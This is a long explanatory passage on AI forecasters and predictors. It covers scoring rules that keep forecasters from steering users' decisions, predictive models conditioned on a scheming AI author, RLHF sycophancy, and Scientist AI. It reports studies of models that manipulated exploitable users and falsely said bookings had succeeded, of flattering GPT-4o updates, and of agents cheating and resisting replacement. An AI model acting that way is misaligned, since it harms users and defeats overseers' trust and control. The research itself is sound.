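Suppose two copies of an oracle each forecast one event without seeing the other's forecast. Both are myopic and optimize only their own scores. If one copy exaggerates, its squared error rises by 0.01, but people's reaction makes the other copy's event easier to predict and lowers that copy's error by 0.04. A copy that considers only what it causes reports honestly, because exaggerating would only raise its own error. Copies that each assume the other will make the same decision compare both exaggerating with both being honest. They both exaggerate,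 because each one's error is then 0.03 lower.

The same reasoning can apply to a single oracle answering at different times. Suppose an oracle makes a forecast in January that resolves in December, and people will ask it a hundred other questions in between. If it slants its answers to help its other forecasts come true, that is evidence that it will do the same on those hundred occasions, which makes the January forecast more likely to come true. Myopia was supposed to prevent this, but it can happen even when the oracle chooses each answer only to improve that answer's score. Rubi and Johannes expect oracles that reason this way to be better at slow and subtle manipulation, and oracles that consider only what they cause to be more likely to make open self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments.

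This is the most speculative of the dangers, since it requires a system with a settled decision theory and a good model of its copies, and no experiment supports the argument for it. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce oracles that reason only causally. But an oracle's answers can't change the outcomes in historical data, so a clever acausal reasoner would behave exactly like a causal one until it saw an advantage in behaving differently.

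Designers might try to cut these connections by having an oracle answer as if it didn't exist. But people in that imaginary world who have an important question and no oracle would have good reason to build one. The first oracle would then have to predict the replacement's answer, and the replacement would face the same problem, so the result can again be a self-consistent forecast. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the imaginary world must be one where nobody can build an oracle, which makes it a poor guide to the real world. Random erasures also can't supply training examples from a world where oracles are impossible. A commenter proposed a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, which would differ less from the real world.

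## Forecasts used to choose between actions

A user can get around the influence of a published forecast by asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond to it. In the example where the government rescues a bank if the forecast is gloomy enough, no single forecast could be correct, but the pair "0.1 if the government rescues the bank, 0.8 if it doesn't" stays correct whatever the government does. Climate scientists already publish such forecasts when they predict global temperatures for several levels of pollution.

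People also need these conditional forecasts when they make a decision, since they want to know what would happen if they did A rather than B.

Conditional forecasts avoid the earlier problem only if they influence the outcome solely through the action they name. If depositors panic when they read the 0.8, the forecast affects the bank by a second route and may be wrong again. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a second route is possible, a designer who knows only which variables affect which can't be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks about lunch at several restaurants without specifying the meal. The forecaster could get the professor to order something cheap at one of them by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the food there. The professor could fix this by asking about each dish.

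### Steering the user

A harder problem is that people observe only the result of the action they take. Suppose plan A would save a bank with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. A regulator asks an adviser to forecast both probabilities and carries out the plan with the higher forecast. The adviser's penalty is the squared error of the forecast for that plan.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan carried out | Adviser's expected penalty | Bank's chance of survival |
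|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The adviser gains by lying about plan A, because plan B's near-certain failure is easier to predict. When a forecaster called banks certain to fail and only 80% of them failed, its record eventually showed the exaggeration. The adviser's record shows no error, because the regulator keeps choosing plan B. The adviser gives each bank a 0.1 chance of surviving under that plan, and one in ten does.

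The adviser may also lie about the plan that the regulator carries out. Suppose B is so much cheaper that the regulator chooses it whenever the forecast for B is at least 0.2. An adviser who reports 0.2 for B expects a total penalty of 0.10 (0.01 for the error and 0.09 for the unpredictability), still far below 0.24.

Advisers can have other reasons to steer a decision. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of several actions and the market cancels all bets on actions that nobody takes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a trader could exploit such a market. A company wants to invest in either solar or wind energy, and the market puts their chances of profit at 2/3 and 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays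 traders for improving on the previous forecast. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a user consults one forecaster and always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the user gets both the best action and an honest forecast for it. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't reward the forecaster more when the bank survives than when it fails.

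### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues secure honesty by having the user choose partly at random. Every action must have some chance of being the one taken, and the user divides the forecaster's score by that chance. A plan that the regulator carries out one time in ten counts ten times as much when it happens, so the chances cancel:

expected penalty = (chance of A) × (penalty for A)/(chance of A) + the same for B = penalty for A + penalty for B.

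The adviser therefore faces the same expected penalty as if the regulator tested both plans every time. Suppose the regulator carries out the plan with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting A as 0.05 raises that penalty by 0.55², or about 0.30, so the adviser no longer gains by lying.

Randomising without the division isn't enough. The honest adviser would then expect a penalty of 0.225 and the lying one about 0.135, because the regulator would rarely test the lie. Chen and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students neglect the others, unless the assistant gives the rarely graded questions more weight.

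With a small exception for some single-expert schemes, a user who wants honest forecasts can't rule out any action in advance. If two advisers disagree only about an action that nobody will ever take, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can be honest for at most one of them.

This requirement is a problem when an action is dangerous. Suppose the operator of a nuclear reactor asks what would happen if someone switched off the cooling pumps. To get an honest answer this way, the operator must have some chance of switching them off. If that chance is one in a thousand, an operator who faces a thousand such decisions has a 63% chance of doing it at least once. A chance of one in a million would make accidents rare, but a learner would then see only about one result per million decisions, and dividing by the probability would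 multiply that result's penalty by a million.

The threat must also be credible. An operator who reads that an action would melt the core will probably refuse to take it, and a forecaster that expects the refusal has no reason to be accurate about the pumps. Chen and colleagues recognise that their method can require a user to risk an action after learning that it is bad.

An erasure event also uses randomness to keep answers honest, but the user loses only an answer. The regulator could likewise leave some conditional forecasts unread until after choosing a plan, so that they couldn't influence the choice. But this would only test forecasts for plans that regulators choose without advice. Nobody would choose to switch off the pumps, so the forecast for that plan would never be tested.

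### Rewarding good results

Giving up symmetry also avoids the 2010 result. Chen and colleagues suggest that the company ask one expert for a recommendation and pay that expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants the company to choose well, so the company can always follow the advice without randomising.

A share of the profit gives the expert no reason to state the chance of success accurately. Boeken and colleagues (whose paper appeared in 2025) add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to change which action the expert prefers. In the bank example, let the adviser earn 1 if the bank survives, plus 0.4 times (1 − squared error). Honest advice leads to plan A and earns

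0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.904,

while steering the regulator to plan B earns

0.1 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.464.

The bonus must be smaller than the difference between the plans' chances of success, which is 0.5 here, so the regulator needs a rough idea of that difference beforehand.

This makes the adviser an agent, which may be acceptable when the result is as easy to define as a bank's survival. Hudson objects that for broader questions, users would have to specify what they value. The method can also fail if an outcome changes what users want or prevents them from reporting it honestly.

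### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's proposal keeps a symmetric rule and lets the user always take the best action, but it needs at least two forecasters. Each forecaster is scored on how much its accuracy exceeds the average of the others. With two forecasters, the first one's score is the second one's penalty minus its own. The scores add up to zero, so Hudson calls this a zero-sum competition.

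If the forecasters steer the regulator to an easily predicted plan, both penalties fall by the same amount and neither forecaster gains. For each plan, the regulator uses the more hopeful of the two forecasts, and then carries out the plan that looks better. The possible lies turn out as follows:

| First forecaster: A, B | Second forecaster: A, B | Plan carried out | First one's expected score | Second one's expected score |
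|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | A | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.1 | B | −0.64 | 0.64 |

If both forecasters understate A, either can gain 0.30 by telling the truth, so the shared lie isn't stable. A forecaster that oversells B gets the regulator to try B, and the result exposes the error. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its report, the user takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. (With two forecasters, the regulator can also average their forecasts, provided the regulator's preferences meet a standard consistency condition.)

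Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum, so ordinary training for accuracy is unlikely to produce the guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't cover actions that nobody takes. In the example, both forecasters could report 0.4 for B without affecting their scores. A forecaster could expose the other's lie only by getting the regulator to try B, which would mean forecasting above 0.6 and making a larger error itself. Under the logarithmic rule, exposing an extreme lie would be worthwhile, because a forecaster that gives B no chance has an infinite expected penalty if the regulator tries B.

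Users who want honest forecasts for several actions can choose between them at random. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Hudson lets users limit the random choice to actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, so the reactor's operator never has to risk switching off the pumps. The forecasts for the excluded actions may still be inaccurate, but the forecasters can't gain by making a good action look bad enough to exclude.

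A user with many options can also search them efficiently. In Hudson's method, the user splits the options into two halves and asks the AI what would happen if they went on to choose from each half. The user keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats the process, so a list of 1,024 plans takes ten comparisons.

### When the forecasters know different things

Hudson's proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing and reports 0.5 for every plan. Its penalty is always 0.25, so the first forecaster's score is 0.25 minus its own penalty, and it can again raise its expected score by steering the regulator's choice. If the regulator averages the forecasts, the first forecaster can report A as 0.05 and B as 0.1. The averages are then 0.275 for A and 0.3 for B, so the regulator carries out B. The first forecaster expects to score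 0.16, compared with 0.01 if it reports honestly.

Two copies of the same model would know the same things. But if each copy assumes the other will always give the same answer as it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it says, so the competition gives it no reason to be honest. The method works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed, and no current training method guarantees this.

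Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the user's choice. Without competition, a model became very accurate about the actions users took but less accurate about actions in general, and users' results stopped improving. Both kinds of accuracy and users' results kept improving when models competed.

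In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from that model removed more of the steering, and removed it faster, than training that only stopped rewarding influence. Competition between identical predictions did no better than stopping the reward. These results support the mechanism in a case where Hudson built the incentive to steer into the training, but they don't show how a large language model would behave.

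Boeken and colleagues proposed scoring ordinary forecasts in batches, which takes unpredictability out of the penalty. This also works for conditional forecasts. An honest forecast for the plan that is carried out has an expected penalty of zero, whether the plan is A or B, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the regulator to B. However, it isn't penalized for doing so, because nobody tests the false forecast for A.

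### Conditioning and intervening

Even an honest conditional forecast can be bad advice. The question "How likely is a bank to fail if it receives an emergency loan?" can be about the banks that receive loans, or about what would happen if the regulator gave a bank a loan. A forecaster answering the first question conditions on the loan, treating it as evidence about the bank. The second question requires working out the effect of an intervention.

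Suppose a regulator has records of 100 shaky banks and 100 sound ones. Past regulators gave most of the loans to shaky banks.

| | Received a loan | Received no loan |
|---|---|---|
| Shaky banks | 54 of 90 failed | 8 of 10 failed |
| Sound banks | 1 of 10 failed | 18 of 90 failed |
| All banks | 55 of 100 failed | 26 of 100 failed |

A loan lowers the chance of failure from 0.8 to 0.6 for shaky banks and from 0.2 to 0.1 for sound ones. But a forecaster that conditions on whether a bank received a loan reports a 0.55 chance of failure with a loan and 0.26 without one, so the regulator stops lending. Half the banks then fail, although the regulator expected only about a quarter to. If every bank had received a loan, 35% would have failed.

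The forecaster hasn't lied, and its forecasts of 0.55 and 0.26 would earn the best score on the old records. Competition wouldn't help, because a second forecaster with the same records would also score best by reporting those numbers. Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that nothing outside the forecast influences both the choice of action and the outcome, but here the bank's condition influences both.

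A forecaster that knew which banks were shaky could make separate forecasts for shaky and sound banks, and its conditional forecasts would lead to the right choice. But past regulators may have acted on an unrecorded private conversation with a bank's director. Assigning the loans by lottery would solve this problem, because which banks received loans would then not depend on their condition. The random choices that Chen and colleagues require therefore also make conditional forecasts measure the effects of actions.

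The distinction also matters for language models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting useful work from them by conditioning them on carefully chosen situations. A model given a description of a situation may treat it as evidence about how the situation came about.

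## Language models as predictors, before and after training on approval

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. They begin with pretraining, in which they take an enormous body of existing text and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each next word. The product is called a base model. Later they train it on example conversations, and then by reward, for answers that people like or tasks that it completes. Pretraining and training on approval raise different quantities:

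- pretraining: the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next word of a text that already exists;
- training on approval: the average rating that a judge gives to answers written by the model.

Before training on approval, a language model's answers don't affect the text it is scored on predicting, so, as with training on resolved questions, it can't improve its score by changing the outcome. In training on approval, the score is a judge's reaction to the answer, so training selects answers for their effect on at least one reader, the judge.

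Base models come closer than any other widely used systems to a predictor that nobody has rewarded for the effects of its answers. But they predict text, so given the words "The chance that this bank will fail is", a base model predicts how a writer would finish the sentence, and that writer may be wrong or lying.

### Predicting a document that nobody has written

Hubinger and colleagues want to use base models to get research that nobody has done yet. A user describes a situation, such as a good research group publishing a technical report, and the model predicts the text of the report. To predict it well, the model has to infer what sort of world would contain such a document. If the user writes that a team started a project a year ago, the model has to estimate what the team has done since.

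Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had already had some training on feedback, wrote that there was no single solution. When the heading also included "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is an alignment research group), the model announced a full solution. The new heading made an ambitious report more likely than a vague essay, but such a report can claim a solution without containing one.

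Users can only give the model things that could appear in its data. Hubinger and colleagues compare this data to the view from a set of cameras. A user can supply a news article that says a bank is financially sound, but not the fact itself. The model then has to allow for every explanation of the article, including that the journalist was mistaken.

A report dated 2050 raises a similar difficulty, because on today's internet such a document is probably fiction. In informal tests, a GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles to be fake when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Developers could train a model on texts in the order they appeared, so that it always predicts forward in time, or attach a reliable date and source to every text.

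### When the predicted author is a scheming AI

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that an AI would have written the document. In 1990, an extraordinarily strong game of chess was probably played by a grandmaster, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, the better the research that a user asks for, the more likely it is that an AI would have written it. That AI may be scheming, meaning that it hides its own goals and writes to manipulate its readers. The predictor would then output its best guess at a manipulative text, a possibility that Byrnes had noticed with the oracle in Mexico. The predictor could do harm this way without being superintelligent, just as a person who did their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write could be dangerous to listen to.

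Let s be the probability, according to the model, that a scheming superintelligence already exists and can fake whatever the user describes. Let h be the probability that there is no such AI and people write the document. The probability that the predicted author is the AI is then

s/(s + h).

Suppose that s is one in 10,000. With invented values for h, three requests compare as follows:

| Requested document | h | Probability that the predicted author is the AI |
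|---|---|---|
| A modest research paper | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| A full solution to alignment within a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| A full solution by researchers who survive a nuclear war and work for decades | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

One suggested remedy is to condition the model on a nuclear war. The war would set back AI development and give the surviving researchers time to work, so the model would be less likely to predict that somebody builds a dangerous AI in the meantime. But this doesn't help if such an AI already exists, and the war is improbable, which keeps h small.

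Developers could lower s by training only on text from before powerful AI was likely to exist, but they would lose a great deal of data. They could also remove all AI-written text, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. A few missed texts would contradict that lesson, though, and a scheming AI could get people to write what it wants.

Another remedy is to split a hard problem into many modest requests. Users can't feed the results of one request into the next, because a year's research that appears overnight is improbable and so suggests that an AI wrote it. They also can't make unlimited requests, because if each one independently carries a 0.1% risk of a manipulative answer, a thousand will produce about one on average.

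Hubinger and colleagues recommend never asking for more than the model can do, since an overambitious request adds risk without improving the answer. They hope that careful descriptions can safely get work up to the level that a group of very capable people could achieve in about five years. They also concede that predicting the future is fairly safe if scheming AIs are unlikely to arise, but dangerous if they are likely to, which is when people most need the help.

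A separate risk is that the model treats its data as the output of a simulation whose owner could change the simulated world at any moment. Users can't rule this out with careful descriptions, because a simulation could contain anything they describe. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore want tools for inspecting the model's internals.

Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that advanced systems trained to imitate would probably not cause human extinction. Hubinger and colleagues also think imitating real people would be fairly safe. Their own proposal is riskier because it involves asking a model for work beyond anything the people in the data have produced, and the predicted author of such work may not be a person.

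### What approval changes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train the model to write answers that would get high ratings. They often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(rating/β).

Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and judges rate those answers one point higher than the rest. Training raises the share of flattering answers to 40% with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 93% with β = 0.25.

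The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the rating as evidence. Hubinger and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Korbak and colleagues. It suggests that the trained model may still be a predictor, but now of the kind of answer that gets a high rating. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. Alternatively, training may have turned the machinery for predicting people who pursue goals into an agent that pursues goals itself. Careful descriptions would still help with a predictor, but there is no reason to expect them to restrain an agent.

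In either case, the flattering answers in the example multiplied because judges liked them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences (RLHF) increases sycophancy, the usual research term for flattery and undue agreement, when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highly rated ones. The proposed remedy is to consider only models no more sycophantic than the starting model and choose the one closest to the usual result of RLHF. This leaves in place whatever sycophancy the starting model already had.

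### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Training a model on people's reactions can produce behaviour worse than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes an experiment that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback.

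Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave worse feedback when told about it.

In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. This is the bank forecaster's trick again. These conversations lasted only two turns, so the model didn't need a long-term plan. (A judge who approved each piece of advice before the user acted on it would at least remove this particular reward.)

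The researchers then made only 2% of the users in a therapy setting easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

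The experiment shows that training on users' reactions can produce manipulative strategies that nobody asked for. It can't show how often commercial training has such effects, because the simulated users were designed to be exploitable and some of their reactions were unrealistic. The reward for users' reactions produced the behaviour, so the experiment isn't evidence against pure predictors.

### OpenAI's flattering update

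OpenAI had a related problem with real users in 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Both are OpenAI's own accounts, and the longer one presents its diagnosis as an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings reward from the effects of the other changes.

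Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Even if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had not been part of the reward, OpenAI would still have been selecting for a model that pleased people, much as the owner of the forecasting programs in the hundred towns favoured exaggeration without asking for it.

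### Flattery before any reward

If approval were the only cause of sycophancy, base models would be free of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on every copy. Averaged over the three models, the sycophancy scores in per cent were:

| Test | Base model | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
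|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Flatters the user when giving personal advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase, in personal advice, came when developers trained the models to imitate example answers, a stage that does not involve rewarding the models' own output.

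But someone has to choose the examples, and OpenAI takes its own from humans or existing models. An existing model may already have learned from people's ratings to flatter, so approval could affect a new model through the examples alone. The scores are not enough to tell whether this happens.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of models from five families. They measured how strongly a model favours its answer to a multiple-choice question and how far a user's claim shifts that preference. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, so the right answer leads by three to one. A claim that doubles the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one cuts the lead to 1.5 to one, and the model keeps its answer. A second model that started with a lead of 1.5 to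 one would change its answer in response to the same shift. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more independent, although both gave the claim the same weight.

Every base model shifted its answers towards claims in the prompt, and shifted them more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This is reasonable for a predictor, since a professor's opinion is evidence about the answer. But when the models had already answered and the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training gave way more often than its base model. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

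The 68% in the first row of Yang and colleagues' results seems to contradict this, but their models faced a series of rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, which is much stronger pressure than a bare objection. Yao and colleagues also mention a study in which small base models gave in to a bare challenge about half the time, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved.

These results bear on pure predictors, at least those that predict text. A base model can produce an agreeable falsehood because agreeable replies are common in the kind of document it is continuing, even though nobody selected the falsehood for its effect. So removing the reward for approval removes one cause of flattery but doesn't make a text predictor honest.

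### Why agents misbehave

By September 2026, AI agents had escaped containment, cheated on tasks and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes this behavior to a combination of imitation and reward.

Bengio argues that the people who wrote the training text were pursuing goals, so a model that imitates them reproduces their goal-seeking, including efforts to survive and control their circumstances. Developers then reward the model for reasoning that leads to correct answers, actions that complete tasks, and behaviour that human raters approve of. After this training, the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent can come to resist replacement even though nobody rewarded it for that. Agents with overlapping goals also benefit from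 communicating with each other. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change their training methods.

He presents these ideas as hypotheses. They support the approach of LawZero, the organisation he founded, which is a reason to compare them with other explanations.

If the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is true, a misbehaving agent may be predicting what a certain kind of AI character would do rather than seeking reward. Developers might then solve the problem by getting the model to predict a better character. An agent that predicts a character should misbehave mainly in situations that resemble stories about AI, while an agent that seeks reward should also exploit scoring errors that nobody has written about. Cheating on assigned tasks looks more like reward-seeking. Character prediction explains resistance to being replaced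 by a new version, one of Bengio's examples, at least as well as reward-seeking does.

A narrower explanation is that deception happens when honesty gets in the way of a task. A Newsday column quotes an incident report in which the AI Security Institute wrote that a model's deception had "emerged as a byproduct" of its attempt at a difficult task. This explanation doesn't require a lasting drive to survive, and it fits the part of Bengio's account about rewards for completing tasks. The column attributes the deception to reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues blame flattery more on developers' choice of training data than on users' preferences.

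Only the part about imitation applies to a base model. If asked to continue a story in which an AI is about to be shut down, the model may well print an escape plan, even though nobody has trained it to produce plans that work. The plan could still do harm if a program carried out whatever the model printed. LawZero's proposed training avoids rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers and, because of this risk, also teaches it to distinguish what people write from what is true.

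## Scientist AI: how the predictor is trained

Scientist AI is a design for a predictor that neither imitates people nor learns to please its readers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design without equations. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal safety case that defines the design mathematically and proves theorems about it. The safety case also changes how the system handles the effects of its own answers.

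### Means of acting, goals and intelligence

The 2025 design is based on three properties of an agent: affordances (means of acting on the world), goals, and intelligence, which is the ability to learn about the world and reason from what it has learned. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, has no affordances. Each property comes in degrees, and Bengio and colleagues argue that people could lose control of an AI only if it had all three. Removing one should therefore prevent most such dangers, but they limit two as a precaution. Scientist AI should have few affordances and no goals, while its intelligence can still grow.

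The Scientist AI proposal defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. For example, a chess program prefers winning to losing. By this definition, a program that estimates whether an X-ray shows a tumour has no goal if developers train it only to give accurate probabilities, but it has one if they count missed tumours double.

Most of the predictor's safety has to come from its lack of goals, because limits on how it can act give less protection. It outputs only probabilities, so it can't slant its wording, but in the bank example a published probability was enough to frighten depositors.

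### Averaging over theories

The 2025 design has two components. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. It weights each theory by its prior probability (its probability before considering the data) multiplied by the probability that the theory gives to the data. Short theories start with an advantage because every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior. Updating the prior on the data gives new probabilities, called the posterior.

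Suppose two theories explain past bank failures equally well, but one takes three more bits to state. It then has an eighth of the other's weight, so the weights are 8/9 and 1/9. If the short theory gives a merger a 0.1 chance of ruining the bank and the long one gives it a 0.9 chance, the answer is

8/9 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19.

Both theories fit the data, so ordinary training could settle on either one. The system would then report 0.1 or 0.9 without indicating that another explanation existed. For a system that checks dangerous actions, reporting the average is much safer than confidently reporting 0.1.

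Separating the two components should also reduce the amount of real data needed. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can learn from practice games generated from the rules. In the same way, the world model would generate artificial examples to train the inference machine, and real data would be needed only to identify the right theories. When the 2025 design appeared, researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading AI systems.

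The short-term plan was to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. The full design starts from an untrained network so that it doesn't inherit the tendencies of a model that has learned to imitate people.

### Claims and facts

The 2026 version begins by rewriting the training data, a step called contextualisation. A web page with the words "the bank is sound" shows only that somebody wrote them, so software would turn it into a record of who made the claim, where and when. The software would record only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as plain facts.

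*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's plain-language overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim. In the rewritten data, each page becomes a true record of what somebody said. Adding more of these records teaches the predictor about people who believe in a flat Earth, without necessarily changing its own estimate of whether the Earth is flat.

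The same method handles text that is neither true nor false. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which is a statement about the world. Moral claims can go into the data the same way, so the designers don't have to decide whether such claims have a truth value. They don't promise that the predictor will discover moral truths.

Suppose the chair of a bank says that it is sound. Half of such banks are sound, and the chair says so at 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. A text predictor should expect the chair to write "sound" with a probability of 0.925. Asked whether the bank really is sound, Scientist AI should answer

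(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51,

because the chair's statement is almost worthless as evidence. Now an independent auditor, who approves 90% of sound banks and 20% of unsound ones, approves this one. The answer rises to 0.83. The predictor has to learn from the data how reliable chairs and auditors are, so every claim needs to keep its source.

Sorting mistakes could do a lot of damage because the predictor treats factual records as certain. The rules also leave room for judgement. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record, although it is a conclusion from many measurements rather than a measurement. They expect occasional errors, and propose checking suspicious records and making the predictor's answers more cautious where the data may be wrong.

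### Proposing hidden facts

Most of the data would be claims, so the predictor would have few plain facts from which to learn what "X is true" means. A second model, called the explainer, therefore proposes hidden statements that could explain each record, and the predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. For the chair's claim, the explainer might propose that the chair is hiding losses. It must also propose that the bank is sound, because the design requires "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody claims X. Training adjusts the predictor so that its estimates for the hidden statements help explain the records.

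The explainer can also help with a hard question after training. Asked whether the bank will fail by June, it might again propose that the bank is sound. Suppose the predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.83, and gives failure a probability of 0.05 if the bank is sound and 0.6 if it isn't. The answer is then

0.83 × 0.05 + 0.17 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14.

In practice the system would sample several sets of hidden statements and average the results. It could print the statements along with the answer, so that people could see how the system reached it.

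Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the explainer to be neutral. It can propose a misleading argument as long as the predictor judges the argument fairly, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But the predictor can only judge what the explainer proposes, so an explainer that never suggested hidden losses could still distort the average.

All of this depends on the predictor treating "X is true" as a statement about the world and not as "well-informed people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to do so because one fact can explain many records. If a compound is poisonous, for example, that fact explains laboratory reports, warning labels and newspaper stories in every language. This argument is convincing for poisons, but less so for subjects on which most people share a mistake, because a common opinion also explains many records. The designers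 treat the expected behavior as an assumption to test, for example by asking the same question in different languages, or by asking both whether X is true and whether people say X.

### A fixed target

Training moves the predictor towards the posterior for one fixed dataset. The training objective is zero if the predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so the predictor only approximates it. But the prior and the data completely determine the posterior, so it doesn't depend on what users want to hear or on what happens after they read an answer.

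Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its only aim in answering is this target. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading or too limited.

They particularly want to avoid confident errors. With a margin of 0.1, the predictor makes such an error if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. They prove that these errors become rare with enough computing power. However, the proof assumes that the predictor gets ever closer to the posterior on the questions people ask, which is most of what a sceptic would want them to prove.

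If a question's premise has a probability of zero, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective equally well. A system with hidden goals could then choose its answers to influence its readers, so the 2025 design excludes questions whose premises contradict each other or the data.

The predictor also has no incentive to seek new data. If two theories fit the records equally well, it averages over them. Scientists can ask which experiment would best distinguish between the theories, then decide whether to run it.

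### Predicting the effects of a released answer

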